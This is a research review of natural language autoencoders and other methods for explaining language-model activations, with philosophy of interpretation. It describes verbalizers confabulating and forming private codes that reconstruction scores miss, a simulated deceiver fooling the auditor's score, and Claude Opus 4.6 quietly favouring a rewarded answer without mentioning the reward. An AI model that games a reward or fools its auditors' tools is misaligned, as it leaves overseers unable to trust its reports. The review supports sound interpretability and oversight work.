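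Li and colleagues also trained a separate model to rebuild the input text from the activations, and passed the rebuilt text to an ordinary copy of Llama. This copy never received an activation, but it answered about as many questions correctly as the trained verbalizer. This isn't surprising, because Nikolaou and colleagues proved that an activation almost always corresponds to a single prompt. A verbalizer could therefore do well by recovering the prompt and answering from what it learned in training. In a further experiment, the verbalizer had learned facts that the target model had not, and it tended to give those facts as though they came from the activation.

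These results show that a right answer is little evidence that a verbalizer conveys privileged information when the answer can be worked out from the input text. They don't rule out that verbalizers sometimes convey such information, since the questions were simple factual ones and the methods were older than the autoencoders described below. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably do well on their tests too. A verbalizer needs its knowledge of the world to produce descriptions, but that knowledge also causes some of its mistakes.

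### How a natural language autoencoder works

A *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA, describes an activation in text. A description counts as good if a second model can rebuild the activation from the text alone, so the method needs no questions or known answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed NLAs at Anthropic, and Sviatoslav Chalnev independently arrived at a closely related method.

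Both models start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt that tells it to describe a vector and contains one placeholder token. The activation h, scaled to a suitable length, takes the place of the placeholder's own vector, and the verbalizer writes a description z made up of four or five snippets of text. The second model, the *reconstructor*, has only the layers up to the one that produced h. It reads z, and an extra set of weights turns its state at the last token into a guess at the activation, AR(z). Training tries to make the average squared distance between the activation and the guess small:

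L = E[ ‖h − AR(z)‖² ]

Researchers usually report this as the *fraction of variance explained*, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − L / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ]

Here h̄ is the average activation. As with sparse autoencoders, 1 is a perfect score and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

We can calculate this for the tiny network. Its four possible inputs produce the activations (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1). Always guessing their average, (1, 0.25), gives an average squared error of 0.69. If a verbalizer wrote only "no input is on" or "some input is on", a good reconstructor could reduce the error to 0.33, for an FVE of 0.52. If it wrote how many inputs were on, the reconstructor could reproduce every activation exactly, for an FVE of 1.

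If the verbalizer wrote "two inputs are on" when none was, and "no input is on" when both were, a reconstructor that had learned this swap would still reproduce every activation exactly. The FVE would still be 1, even though half the descriptions were false. Unrelated words such as "kettle" and "soup" would give the same FVE if the reconstructor had learned what they stood for. The loss compares the original vector with the reconstructed one, so it is low for any text that the reconstructor can turn back into the right vector, whether or not the text is true or readable.

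Something else must therefore keep the text readable. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from plain copies of the target model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, because it had never encountered an activation in place of a word. They added a preliminary stage called a warm start. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 a snippet of text and asked it which four or five features a language model would be using to predict what came next, with the last feature describing the very end of the snippet. They then trained the verbalizer to produce Claude's summary from the corresponding activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This gave an FVE of 0.3–0.4. Claude never had access to the activations, so its summaries are guesses, made from the same text, about another model's processing.

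The remaining training uses reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and each gets a higher reward the closer the reconstructor's guess comes to h. Training makes the higher-reward descriptions more likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor keeps learning from the new descriptions. A penalty helps keep the verbalizer's word choices close to those it made after the warm start. In early runs without a warm start, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while the FVE went up.

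### Anthropic's evidence

The finished NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6–0.8. To measure how accurate the descriptions were, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split them into separate claims and check each one against the text the target model had read. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 28% of claims about named people and things and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. Most of the false claims were still related to the text. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real set of Korean records that the passage didn't mention.

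The share of false claims stayed roughly level during reinforcement learning. This is a little surprising because, on average, deleting a true claim from a description worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one did, so training should favor true claims. But the difference was too noisy for the reconstructor to be much use in checking any single claim.

A stronger kind of evidence comes from interventions. When Claude Opus 4.6 has to complete a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it tends to end the next line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of that line, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit again and again. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the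 difference to the model's activation:

Δ = AR(edited z) − AR(z)
h → h + α·‖h‖·Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. With a large enough α, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. This worked about half the time. Some of the other attempts produced lines like "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers replaced the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text, the rhyme didn't change at all, although the same replacement did work on an older model, Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

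The original description also quoted a heading, "Foolish poetry!", and a request for help with a poem, neither of which was in the prompt. The intervention therefore supports the claim that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit", but not the description's other claims.

In another test, the prompt included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, and adding the resulting difference to the activation, made odd answers more common. Since the edit doesn't push the model toward any particular number, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description had captured one of the model's beliefs. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, answer that the model may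 have reacted as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalized. The altered state could be a belief, a record of the instructions or a leaning toward certain outputs, and the edit would have the same effect in all three cases. They seem right. The original behavior was also fragile, since it didn't appear when the researchers tried to reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

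### An NLA that started from false descriptions

If the loss doesn't favor true descriptions, any truth in them may come from Claude's summaries in the warm start. Researchers tested this by changing the summaries. They trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using Anthropic's released code and 20,000 documents instead of Anthropic's 100,000. Their normal version reached an FVE of 0.70, compared with 0.75 for Anthropic's.

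They first added Cato the Elder's "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary to check whether an irrelevant opinion would survive training. After the warm start, the verbalizer ended every description with this sentence. The sentence disappeared completely after fewer than 100 of about 780 steps of reinforcement learning, probably because descriptions were limited to 150 tokens and a sentence that is the same for every activation wastes space.

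An opinion mixed into the rest of the text might be harder to remove, so the researchers also asked Claude to weave a love of Carthage into its summaries. One summary compared a list to "Carthage's legendary merchant networks". After 100 steps, 9% of the descriptions mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps 0.6% did. At the end, only two in a thousand mentioned it. Neither expressed affection for the city, and one was about Carthage College. This suggests that bias disappears if it doesn't help reconstruction.

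Then they asked Claude for summaries in which every statement was false but related to the text. Claude summarized an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textiles, for instance, by claiming that the craft began in Portuguese fishing villages in the fourteenth century. The researchers trained one NLA from these summaries and compared it with the normal one on 1,000 new texts. Claude Opus 4.8 split the descriptions into claims and judged whether each was true of the text, with partial credit. The researchers call the true claims "plausible" because a claim can be true of the text without accurately describing what the model computed.

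| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false summaries ended up reconstructing activations almost as well as the normal one, but more than 99% of its claims were still false. It was impossible to tell from the two FVE scores alone, 0.70 and 0.68, that one NLA made true claims about ten times as often as the other. Reinforcement learning slightly raised the first NLA's share of true claims but greatly lowered the normal one's.

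False text can carry so much information for two likely reasons. One is that the text was not entirely false. Even when Claude was supposed to make everything up, it almost always quoted the last words of the snippet correctly, and earlier work had found that the paragraph about the last token matters far more for reconstruction than the others. Another NLA, trained only on the final paragraphs of normal summaries, reached an FVE of 0.67, so a correct last word and a few remarks about it seem to be enough for most of the score.

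The other explanation is that the false claims vary consistently with the text. If Claude tends to say that Latin American crafts are from Portugal, a reconstructor can learn to associate "Portugal" with Latin America. The experiment doesn't establish how much each explanation contributes.

The researchers point out that they used one small, rather old model and a small set of documents. Even their normal NLA was much less truthful than Anthropic's for Opus 4.6, even though Anthropic's had a lower FVE (0.61). A better model may produce better descriptions for reasons unrelated to the score. The 0.7% is also not an estimate of how often a real NLA is right, since nobody would deliberately train a real one on falsehoods. But the experiment suggests that if an NLA's summaries were wrong in a way nobody had noticed, its FVE could still be good.

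### Better reconstruction with more confabulation

The drop from 21% to 7.6% conflicts with Anthropic's finding that the rate of false claims hardly changes. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied this more systematically in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. They trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 12B and Apertus v1.5 8B, and followed them through training. A language model judged whether the text supported each claim, contradicted it or did neither. Another judge, which did not see the text, counted writing faults.

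They combined the share of unsupported or contradicted claims and the number of writing faults into a single index. The index rose with the FVE, and the correlations were 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. Two research groups have thus found that confabulation increases during training on small open models, while Anthropic found that it stayed level on its own models, so the trend may depend on the model or on the judge.

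The descriptions also became more useful with training. Lek and colleagues tested this with pairs of texts like "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A judge that saw only the NLA's description had to say who lent the book. Training made descriptions of the right text considerably more helpful than descriptions of the other text in the pair, so the descriptions must have conveyed more than the general topic.

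One example suggests how a description can become more informative and less true at the same time. The text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. A single NLA description gave it as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. All three names are wrong, but the surnames seem to approximate the right one, and a reconstructor might get closer to the activation by combining them. If so, the reward would have encouraged the verbalizer to list several wrong names.

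Lek and colleagues also found that the usual reward gives no credit for some true information. Suppose an activation points right, left, up or down with equal probability. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four. But left and right average to zero, as all four directions do, so the reconstructor's best single guess doesn't improve and the description earns no reward. In their alternative, *Flow-NLA*, the reconstructor receives the activation with random noise added and uses the description to help remove the noise. A noisy activation may be consistent with an original that pointed either right or up. "Horizontal" then rules out up, so the verbalizer is rewarded for writing it.

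| Target model | Anthropic's released NLA | Retrained with the usual reward | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93% | 84% | 72% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83% | 78% | 61% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | – | 81% | 73% |

The percentages are the shares of claims that the text contradicted or didn't support. Flow-NLA lowered these shares and kept the descriptions about as useful, but most claims were still unsupported. The figure for Anthropic's Qwen NLA is close to the Carthage researchers' figure for their normal NLA, although they used a different judge.

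Some of the claims counted as errors in these numbers are correct. For example, "rabbit" had not yet appeared at the line break in the couplet, so a judge who relied on the text might have marked the NLA's most valuable claim as unsupported. A claim about what a model infers or plans can go beyond the text and still be true of the activation, but "Kristopher Ellis" can't be defended on those grounds.

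### Telling activations apart and telling truth from falsehood

A reconstructor needs only enough information to distinguish one activation from others. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested how far this is from distinguishing a true description from a false one. He used a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and took its own reconstructor as the judge. To score a candidate description c of the activation h, the reconstructor turns c into a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between that vector and h:

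score(c) = cos( AR(c), h )

The score is highest when the reconstructed and real activations point in the same direction. This probably makes the NLA look better than it is, because the reconstructor was trained alongside the verbalizer and the comparison uses the real activation, which a human reader couldn't interpret.

For each of 40 conversations, he compared the NLA's description with its descriptions of eight other conversations. The matching description scored higher in all 320 comparisons. He then had a language model write altered versions that changed one, two or four claims but kept nearly all the wording. One changed a user's request for help with trademark compliance to a request for help with copyright. The original scored higher than the altered versions only 56–64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When only one claim was changed, the figure was 60%, with a 95% interval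 of 47–73%, so it could have been chance.

The reconstructor was more sensitive to light rewording than to a changed claim. Replacing one claim with a contrary one increased its angular error by an average of 0.06 degrees, while light rewording that kept every claim the same increased it by 1.78 degrees. Substituting the description of another conversation increased it by about 24 degrees.

There is a difficulty with calling the original descriptions true. Denamganaï assumes that they are, and counts a rival as false if its new content is absent from the conversation. But if most claims from a Qwen NLA are already unsupported, many of his rivals may replace one false claim with another. Even a perfect judge of truth would then have no reason to prefer the original. The 56–64% is therefore hard to read as a measure of how well the reconstructor detects truth. The angles are safer evidence,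 because they show that it barely responds to a changed claim at all. (The work is also a draft by one person about one NLA, and it covers only claims that the conversation itself could settle.)

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) ran a similar test on ordinary web text, changing 1,517 specific claims one at a time and checking whether the reconstruction got worse. It did for only about 2%. This is a lower bound on the share of claims that reflect the activation, since the test also missed most cases of a topic known to be there. Paraphrasing a description did little harm to the reconstruction, but hiding the description's content words ruined the reconstruction. Dingeto concludes that the reconstruction score depends on the gist. Probes also recovered specific facts from the activation much less accurately than the general topic, so most of these facts may not be in the activation.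 In that case, the verbalizer has to omit the details or invent them, and the reward doesn't encourage omitting them.

More troublingly, Dingeto found that in all five ordinary training runs, the verbalizer and the reconstructor developed private codes in which a false statement reliably helped the reconstructor. The runs used small artificial texts made from templates, so he knew exactly what each activation could contain. Of the statements in the code, 53–89% mattered to the reconstructor trained with the verbalizer, but only 8–23% mattered to one trained separately. True statements helped both reconstructors.

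Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes and found little sign of them, but their tests would miss a code made of false statements. Paraphrasing an NLA's descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly. Denamganaï also tried paraphrasing and found no private dialect. These tests can detect a code that depends on exact words or their order, but they leave the claims unchanged. If "Portugal" has come to stand for Latin America, it will still stand for Latin America in French. A separately trained reconstructor is a better check because it hasn't learned what the false statements stand for. It is unknown whether the large NLAs use codes of this kind.

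Reconstruction is good evidence about which activation a description belongs to, but weak evidence that any particular claim in the description is true. Šekrst and Geld explain this difference in terms of two parts of a sentence. The first half of a description might link a state to apologetic words such as "sorry", while the second half explains the state as the model's choice to break bad news gently. The first half may be enough to identify the activation. If so, deleting the second half, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would hardly change the score. The second half affects the score only by moving the rebuilt vector, so a false claim that moves the vector to the right place scores as well as a true one.

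The second half could still often be true, since the verbalizer is a copy of the target model and may be able to describe that model's activations well. But showing this requires evidence other than the score.

### Reading for themes

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read an NLA's output for its themes rather than believing individual sentences. They give more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, and treat the result as a hypothesis to check by other means. They found that claims about themes were true more than twice as often as claims about details. When they ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of a text, claims that had also appeared at earlier tokens were more likely to be true.

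The researchers also think an NLA's unprompted remark is better evidence than an oracle's answer. Some early versions of Opus 4.6 occasionally replied in Russian to a message in English. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply began, and before anything in the message had suggested it. The verbalizer's prompt had not mentioned Russian either. The researchers suspected faulty training data and later found examples in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. A theme in the descriptions had therefore led them to a problem that people could confirm without the NLA.

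A claim that recurs across descriptions of neighboring activations can still be wrong. The activations have much in common and the same verbalizer describes them all, so it can repeat a mistake it is prone to. Ten such descriptions are stronger evidence than one, but much weaker evidence than ten independent descriptions.

A more serious gap is that all the percentages concern claims about the input text, which an auditor can check by reading it. Auditors need help with claims about what the model believes or plans, and nobody has measured how often those are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their results on confabulation don't cover them. Šekrst and Geld object that the advice to verify therefore works best where people need it least. This is a little too strong, because the couplet shows that some plans can be checked. If the description is right, editing it should change the rhyme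 in a predictable way, and about half the time it did. A model's plan to deceive someone would be harder to test this way, because the investigator must know how the model would act without the plan and be able to recognize the difference.

### Training the target model

Dingeto first tried to fix the verbalizer by rewarding it for claims that the reconstruction depended on. Its scores went up, but only because it learned to merge and rearrange sentences, and an independent check found no improvement. His remedy changes the target model instead. In the method he calls RECAP, small linear classifiers, much like probes, read one layer while the model is still training, and try to predict chosen facts about the text. The model's loss becomes

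L_total = L_language + w·L_classifiers

where L_language is the usual error in predicting text and w is a weight. The model thus learns to keep the chosen facts in a form that a simple probe can read. Since the classifiers might develop private codes of their own with the model, Dingeto measured success only with new probes that he trained afterwards.

On the artificial texts, new probes could recover every chosen fact that the activation could hold. New verbalizers stated those facts correctly nearly every time, and the private codes disappeared. Prediction of ordinary text became hardly any worse.

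The results were more mixed on Pythia-160M, a small language model already trained on ordinary text. Dingeto chose 64 words and trained the model to record whether each had occurred recently. A new verbalizer was right 44–46% of the time when it named context words, compared with about 6% for a model without this training. More than half of its statements were still wrong, although the activations contained the information. Given a true claim and a false one, a probe on the RECAP model ranked the true one higher 96% of the time, compared with 82% for the model without this training.

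Dingeto also simulated someone who tries to deceive the auditor by replacing a true word in a description with a false one chosen to keep the reconstruction score high. Choosing the word this way removed about 87% of the drop in score that a lie would normally cause. Editing the text did not affect the probe, which still ranked true claims above the chosen lies 95% of the time. On the model without RECAP, the probe did no better than chance.

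With RECAP, the verbalizer produces a claim and a probe checks it. This provides the independent check that reconstruction lacks, but it again requires labels, which NLAs were meant to avoid. Somebody has to choose the facts in advance and know the right answers during training. For words that Dingeto hadn't chosen, the RECAP model was no easier to check than the other model. RECAP also has to be part of the model's training, and its effect wears off within a few hundred steps of later finetuning without it. It also doesn't show that the model uses what it stores. When Dingeto replaced the activations at the layer in question, the model's behavior hardly changed.

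## Whether only one reading is correct

Dingeto could check claims about an activation because he had chosen the facts himself and knew the right answers. Usually nobody knows the answer in advance, and there may be more than one. Miller claims that a reader needs context to understand a network's states. But full context would not lead every reader to the same account, even for the tiny network.

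### Two exact accounts of the tiny network

The tiny network's output is

y = h1 − 2·h2

The unit h1 is the number of inputs that are on, and h2 is 1 only when both are on, which logicians call AND. So the network counts the ones and subtracts twice AND. But we can also write the formula as

y = (h1 − h2) − h2

The difference h1 − h2 is 0 when both inputs are off and 1 otherwise, which is the OR function. So the network computes OR and subtracts AND.

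| x1 | x2 | h1 (count) | h2 (AND) | h1 − h2 (OR) | Count − 2·AND | OR − AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both accounts are exact, but they seem to conflict on how the network works. In the counting account, the network computes a number that can reach 2, whereas in the OR account every intermediate result is a yes or a no.

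No experiment on the activations can favor one account over the other. Suppose we turn both inputs on, then switch AND off and leave everything else alone. The counting account predicts an output of 2 − 0 = 2, and the OR account predicts 1 − 0 = 1. These predictions differ because "everything else" means the count in one account and OR in the other. If the count stays at 2, the activation changes from (2, 1) to (2, 0). If OR stays at 1, h1 has to fall along with h2, and the activation becomes (1, 0). The network outputs 2 in the first state and 1 in the second, and each account predicts both results once we specify the activation.

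For the tiny network, it is reasonable to prefer the counting account because h1 is an actual unit, while the program never stores h1 − h2. In large models, though, researchers mostly look for directions in the space of activations, not single units, and h1 − h2 is as good a direction as h1.

Many other accounts are wrong. The alternative network described at the start, with units ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2 − x1), gives the same outputs, but its activation is (0, 0) both when no input is on and when both are, so nobody could recover the number of inputs that are on from it.

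### Translating from scratch

The philosopher W. V. Quine argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that human languages also allow rival accounts of this kind. He imagined a linguist studying a language no outsider has translated. A rabbit runs past, somebody says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an attached rabbit part and a brief stage in the rabbit's life, and "gavagai" might refer to either. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at the rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could point first at the ears and then at the feet and ask whether this is the same gavagai, but he would need the local word for "same". If the word he chooses means "belongs together with", the speakers will say yes even if "gavagai" refers to rabbit parts.

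Quine concluded that two translation manuals could each fit everything the speakers would ever say and still give the words different meanings. He called this the *indeterminacy of translation*. In his view, no further fact makes one manual right, so more evidence wouldn't settle the choice. The accounts of the tiny network have a similar structure. Replacing "count" with "OR" changes the translation of one term, and subtracting AND once instead of twice makes up for it.

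In 1973, Donald Davidson described a related project, *radical interpretation*. His interpreter observes which sentences a speaker accepts, and when. This depends on both what the sentences mean and what the speaker believes, and the interpreter starts out knowing neither. Someone who says "It's raining" under a clear sky may be mistaken about the weather or may use "raining" to mean "sunny". Davidson's *principle of charity* tells the interpreter to assume that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true and consistent, and to work out the meanings from there. He accepted that several interpretations might pass this test, and compared them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperature with different numbers.

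David Lewis's reply of 1974 is closer to interpretability. Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that Davidson's interpreter has only behavior to go on, while Lewis's knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out his beliefs, desires and meanings. Lewis also understands charity differently, as giving Karl roughly the beliefs and desires that we would have had in his place, so Karl can be wrong where his evidence was misleading. Lewis was less willing than Davidson to accept that two interpretations could fit equally well. He thought that if all the known constraints allowed two seriously different solutions, there must be constraints we had not yet found.

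Lewis's version of the principle of charity would credit a model with reasonable desires, which an investigator can't assume when trying to find out whether the model is dangerous. It seems safer to apply charity only to beliefs. A model that predicts text well probably represents much of the world correctly, and the investigator can rely on that without assuming anything about the model's goals.

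### Solving for a network's beliefs and goals

Chalmers calls the corresponding project for AI *computational interpretation*. Its aim is to work out a network's *propositional attitudes* from its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and from relevant facts about its environment. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that it is hot outside. An attitude is a stance toward a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true or giving it a probability of 25%. The environment matters because, according to the most popular theories, what a state represents depends partly on the system's surroundings, as with the tiny network in a stairwell and its copy in a courtroom.

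Chalmers notes that knowing which concepts are active in a model doesn't settle what it is representing. If the features for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition leaves the model's attitude open, since a model that represents a war may expect the war or be aiming at it. He therefore proposes a *thought log*, a running list of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, it might list the goal of winning, a judgment that a certain queen move will win (with a probability of 0.8), and the resulting goal of making that move.

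Existing methods supply parts of such a log. Sparse autoencoders list features but don't show how they combine. In a 2024 experiment that Chalmers describes, Jiahai Feng and colleagues used one probe to find names, another to find countries, and a third to match each name to its country. This let them read off propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy", but they had to choose the categories in advance.

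To infer a network's attitudes from its numbers, we also need rules for what makes a state represent one thing rather than another. Chalmers describes two common ones. Under the *information* principle, a state represents what it reliably correlates with, which probes test. Under the *use* principle, a state represents whatever it leads the system to deal with, which interventions test. The information principle works fairly well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. The use principle handles those concepts better but often leaves several candidates for what a state represents. Many theorists now combine the two, though Chalmers says nobody has anything close to a complete theory.

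In a well-known experiment, researchers edited a middle layer of a language model so that it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". We could say that the model now believes the tower is in Rome but can't always retrieve the belief, or that it has acquired something narrower, tied to the words "Eiffel Tower". More prompts might help us choose, but "belief" may not fit either case very well. Chalmers allows for this. He expects people to refine the ordinary categories for AI, and his *generalized* attitudes don't require a mind, so even a thermostat has, in this sense, the goal of reaching 70 degrees.

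Davidson's problem of two unknowns arises again when we try to tell beliefs from goals. In the experiment where Claude Opus 4.6 gave even numbers because a formula in the prompt rewarded them, the model may have wanted the reward and believed that even numbers would earn it. Or it may have wanted to comply with somebody's wishes and taken the formula as a hint about what they were. Both accounts predict that the model will switch to odd numbers if the reward becomes a penalty. They predict different behavior only when the reward conflicts with the wishes of the people involved.

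### Contents for which people have no concept

We can state each of the candidate readings considered so far. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) tell the story of Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network has given her a credit score of 550. She points to one neuron in the middle of the network and asks what its output, 13,483, indicates about her. The bank replies that the number means nothing by itself and that only the network as a whole produces an assessment. The number might also mean something for which neither Lucie nor the bank has a concept.

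Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, argue that this could happen. Suppose people in some community are dying younger and nobody can find out why. An AI system goes through medical records, weather data, crime reports and traffic records, and picks out one crucial factor. Its examples of the factor are certain hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor might be an unnamed disease, which would be easy to deal with, or it might be a kind of cause that cuts across "disease", "violence" and every other category we have.

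A follower of Quine or Davidson could object that an interpreter can always produce some translation. Cappelen and Dever give two reasons for doubting this. We might recognize that a system is sorting things intelligently and still find that none of our categories sorts them in the same way. The method also needs something to work on, such as beliefs, desires or rational action, and an AI system may have none of these. (Chalmers's generalized attitudes would help with the lack of beliefs, but not with the lack of matching categories.)

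They think communication may still be possible. One solution, *bridging*, is to find a content of our own that corresponds to the alien one without being the same. Ours might be similar to the alien content, overlap with part of it, or play a matching role. Their example of a matching role is "ouch", which expresses pain without reporting it. A listener who takes "ouch" to mean "I am in pain" will understand most of what matters, even though it isn't a translation.

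The other solution, *integration*, is to learn the alien concept ourselves. We could easily define a new word, "gloobish", as "having whatever feature the system picks out when its red light flashes", but we would learn nothing about the feature from that definition. To understand the feature, we would need "gloobish" to mean the feature itself, as a child's "uranium" comes to refer to uranium through other people's use of the word. Cappelen and Dever are unsure whether people can get a word's meaning from an AI system in this way.

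Bridging allows more than one reading, but for a different reason from Quine's. If the system's concept lies between several of ours, more than one of ours may approximate it equally well. Readers who disagree about which word to use would then all be slightly wrong, even if the system's own content is definite.

Whether language models have such contents is an open question. The models learn from text that people wrote, which ought to make their concepts similar to ours. But Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, take the possibility seriously, because a model may track whatever helps with prediction or reward without using the categories people use. They also argue that a theory of content for networks would have to distinguish content from mere correlation, explain how a state can misrepresent something, identify which internal states carry the content, and help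 predict the effects of changing them.

These demands also rule out some readings. Cappelen and Dever imagine someone who claims that a pet rock says it is snowing, and explains that rocks get their meanings from the positions of their quartz crystals. We have no reason to accept this, because nothing about the crystals explains why the rock should be right or wrong about the weather. A rule that pairs states with meanings is therefore not enough to justify a reading.

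### Counting the explanations of a small network

The philosophers' rival translations are invented examples. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested how often rival explanations arise in practice, using networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations. They call an explanation *identifiable* if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of standards.

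In one experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to do the same job as the tiny network, giving 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. They then looked for explanations in two ways:

- Starting with the network, they took every possible subnetwork, or *circuit*, deleted everything else and checked whether the circuit still gave the right answers. For each one that did, they looked for ways to interpret every unit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with the unit's activations.
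- Starting with an algorithm, they chose a combination of logic gates that does the job. They then searched the network for groups of units that behaved like the gates, even when the researchers swapped in values from other runs.

Researchers found 85 circuits that worked perfectly, with an average of about 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. When they started from algorithms instead, they tested only two and found 159 perfect ways to locate them in the network, with more than one location for each algorithm.

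These numbers leave out some alternatives, because Méloux and colleagues ignored rival readings that merely swap 0 and 1 and, in the search that began with circuits, didn't consider gates spread over several units. But they counted two explanations as incompatible even when the same algorithm was just in different parts of the network, which is a much milder disagreement than one about the algorithm itself. The test for circuits is also rather weak. A circuit that works after everything else is removed can do the job, but the complete network may rely on a different one.

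The researchers repeated the experiment with many networks and other logic gates. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one location for an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. This suggests that networks trained on more tasks have fewer possible explanations, though the experiments do not show whether the reduction would be large in a language model.

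Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone, which are very small, contained 3,209 working circuits. Nobody can enumerate the explanations of a full language model, but they reasonably argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at that scale should explain why.

### When any algorithm fits

Part of the trouble may be the freedom researchers have in matching an algorithm's variables to a network's activations. In a *causal abstraction* analysis, they choose a reversible function φ, the *alignment map*, that turns an activation into a new list of numbers, some of which stand for the algorithm's variables. To test the match, they run the network on two inputs, copy one variable's value from one run into the other, and convert the result back into an activation. The test succeeds if the network's output then agrees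 with the algorithm's. The share of tests that succeed is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

For the OR account of the tiny network, the map is

φ(h1, h2) = (h1 − h2, h2)

Suppose we run the network on (0, 1), where OR is 1 and AND is 0, and replace the value of AND with its value from the run on (1, 1), which is 1. The algorithm now gives 1 − 1 = 0. Converting OR = 1 and AND = 1 back gives h1 = 2 and h2 = 1, so the network outputs 2 − 2 = 0, as predicted.

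This φ is linear, which means that it only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require that. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ may be any reversible function, then every algorithm for a task fits every network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as strings of text can.
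2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

The theorem concerns swaps of values that actual inputs can produce, which are the ones researchers normally use. It holds roughly because, if each activation comes from only one input, a sufficiently complicated map can in effect look up the input, run the algorithm on it and output the value of each variable. When a researcher changes one of these values, the map can return an activation that leads to the output the algorithm would give. The map then contains the algorithm, and the network contributes little more than a record of the input. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam similarly argued that even a rock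 carries out every computation of a certain simple kind if we may match its states to the computation however we like.

Nikolaou and colleagues presented the fact that a language model's states preserve the whole prompt as a sound basis for interpretability. In this theorem, the same property lets too many explanations succeed. The tiny network lacks this property, because (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same activation. An algorithm that still depends at that point on whether x1 is on cannot fit the network, however complicated the map.

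A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps. One of their tests used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm identifies the repeated name and then gives the other one. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights, and only the two largest had learned the task. With complicated maps, the algorithm perfectly fitted models with random weights at every size. A random model can't do the task at all, so the fit must have come mostly from the map.

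The results with linear maps made more sense. As the largest model learned the task, its score with a linear map rose roughly in step with its accuracy. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to take this as support for linear maps, but say they can't justify that formally. But the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even they may learn some of the task themselves.

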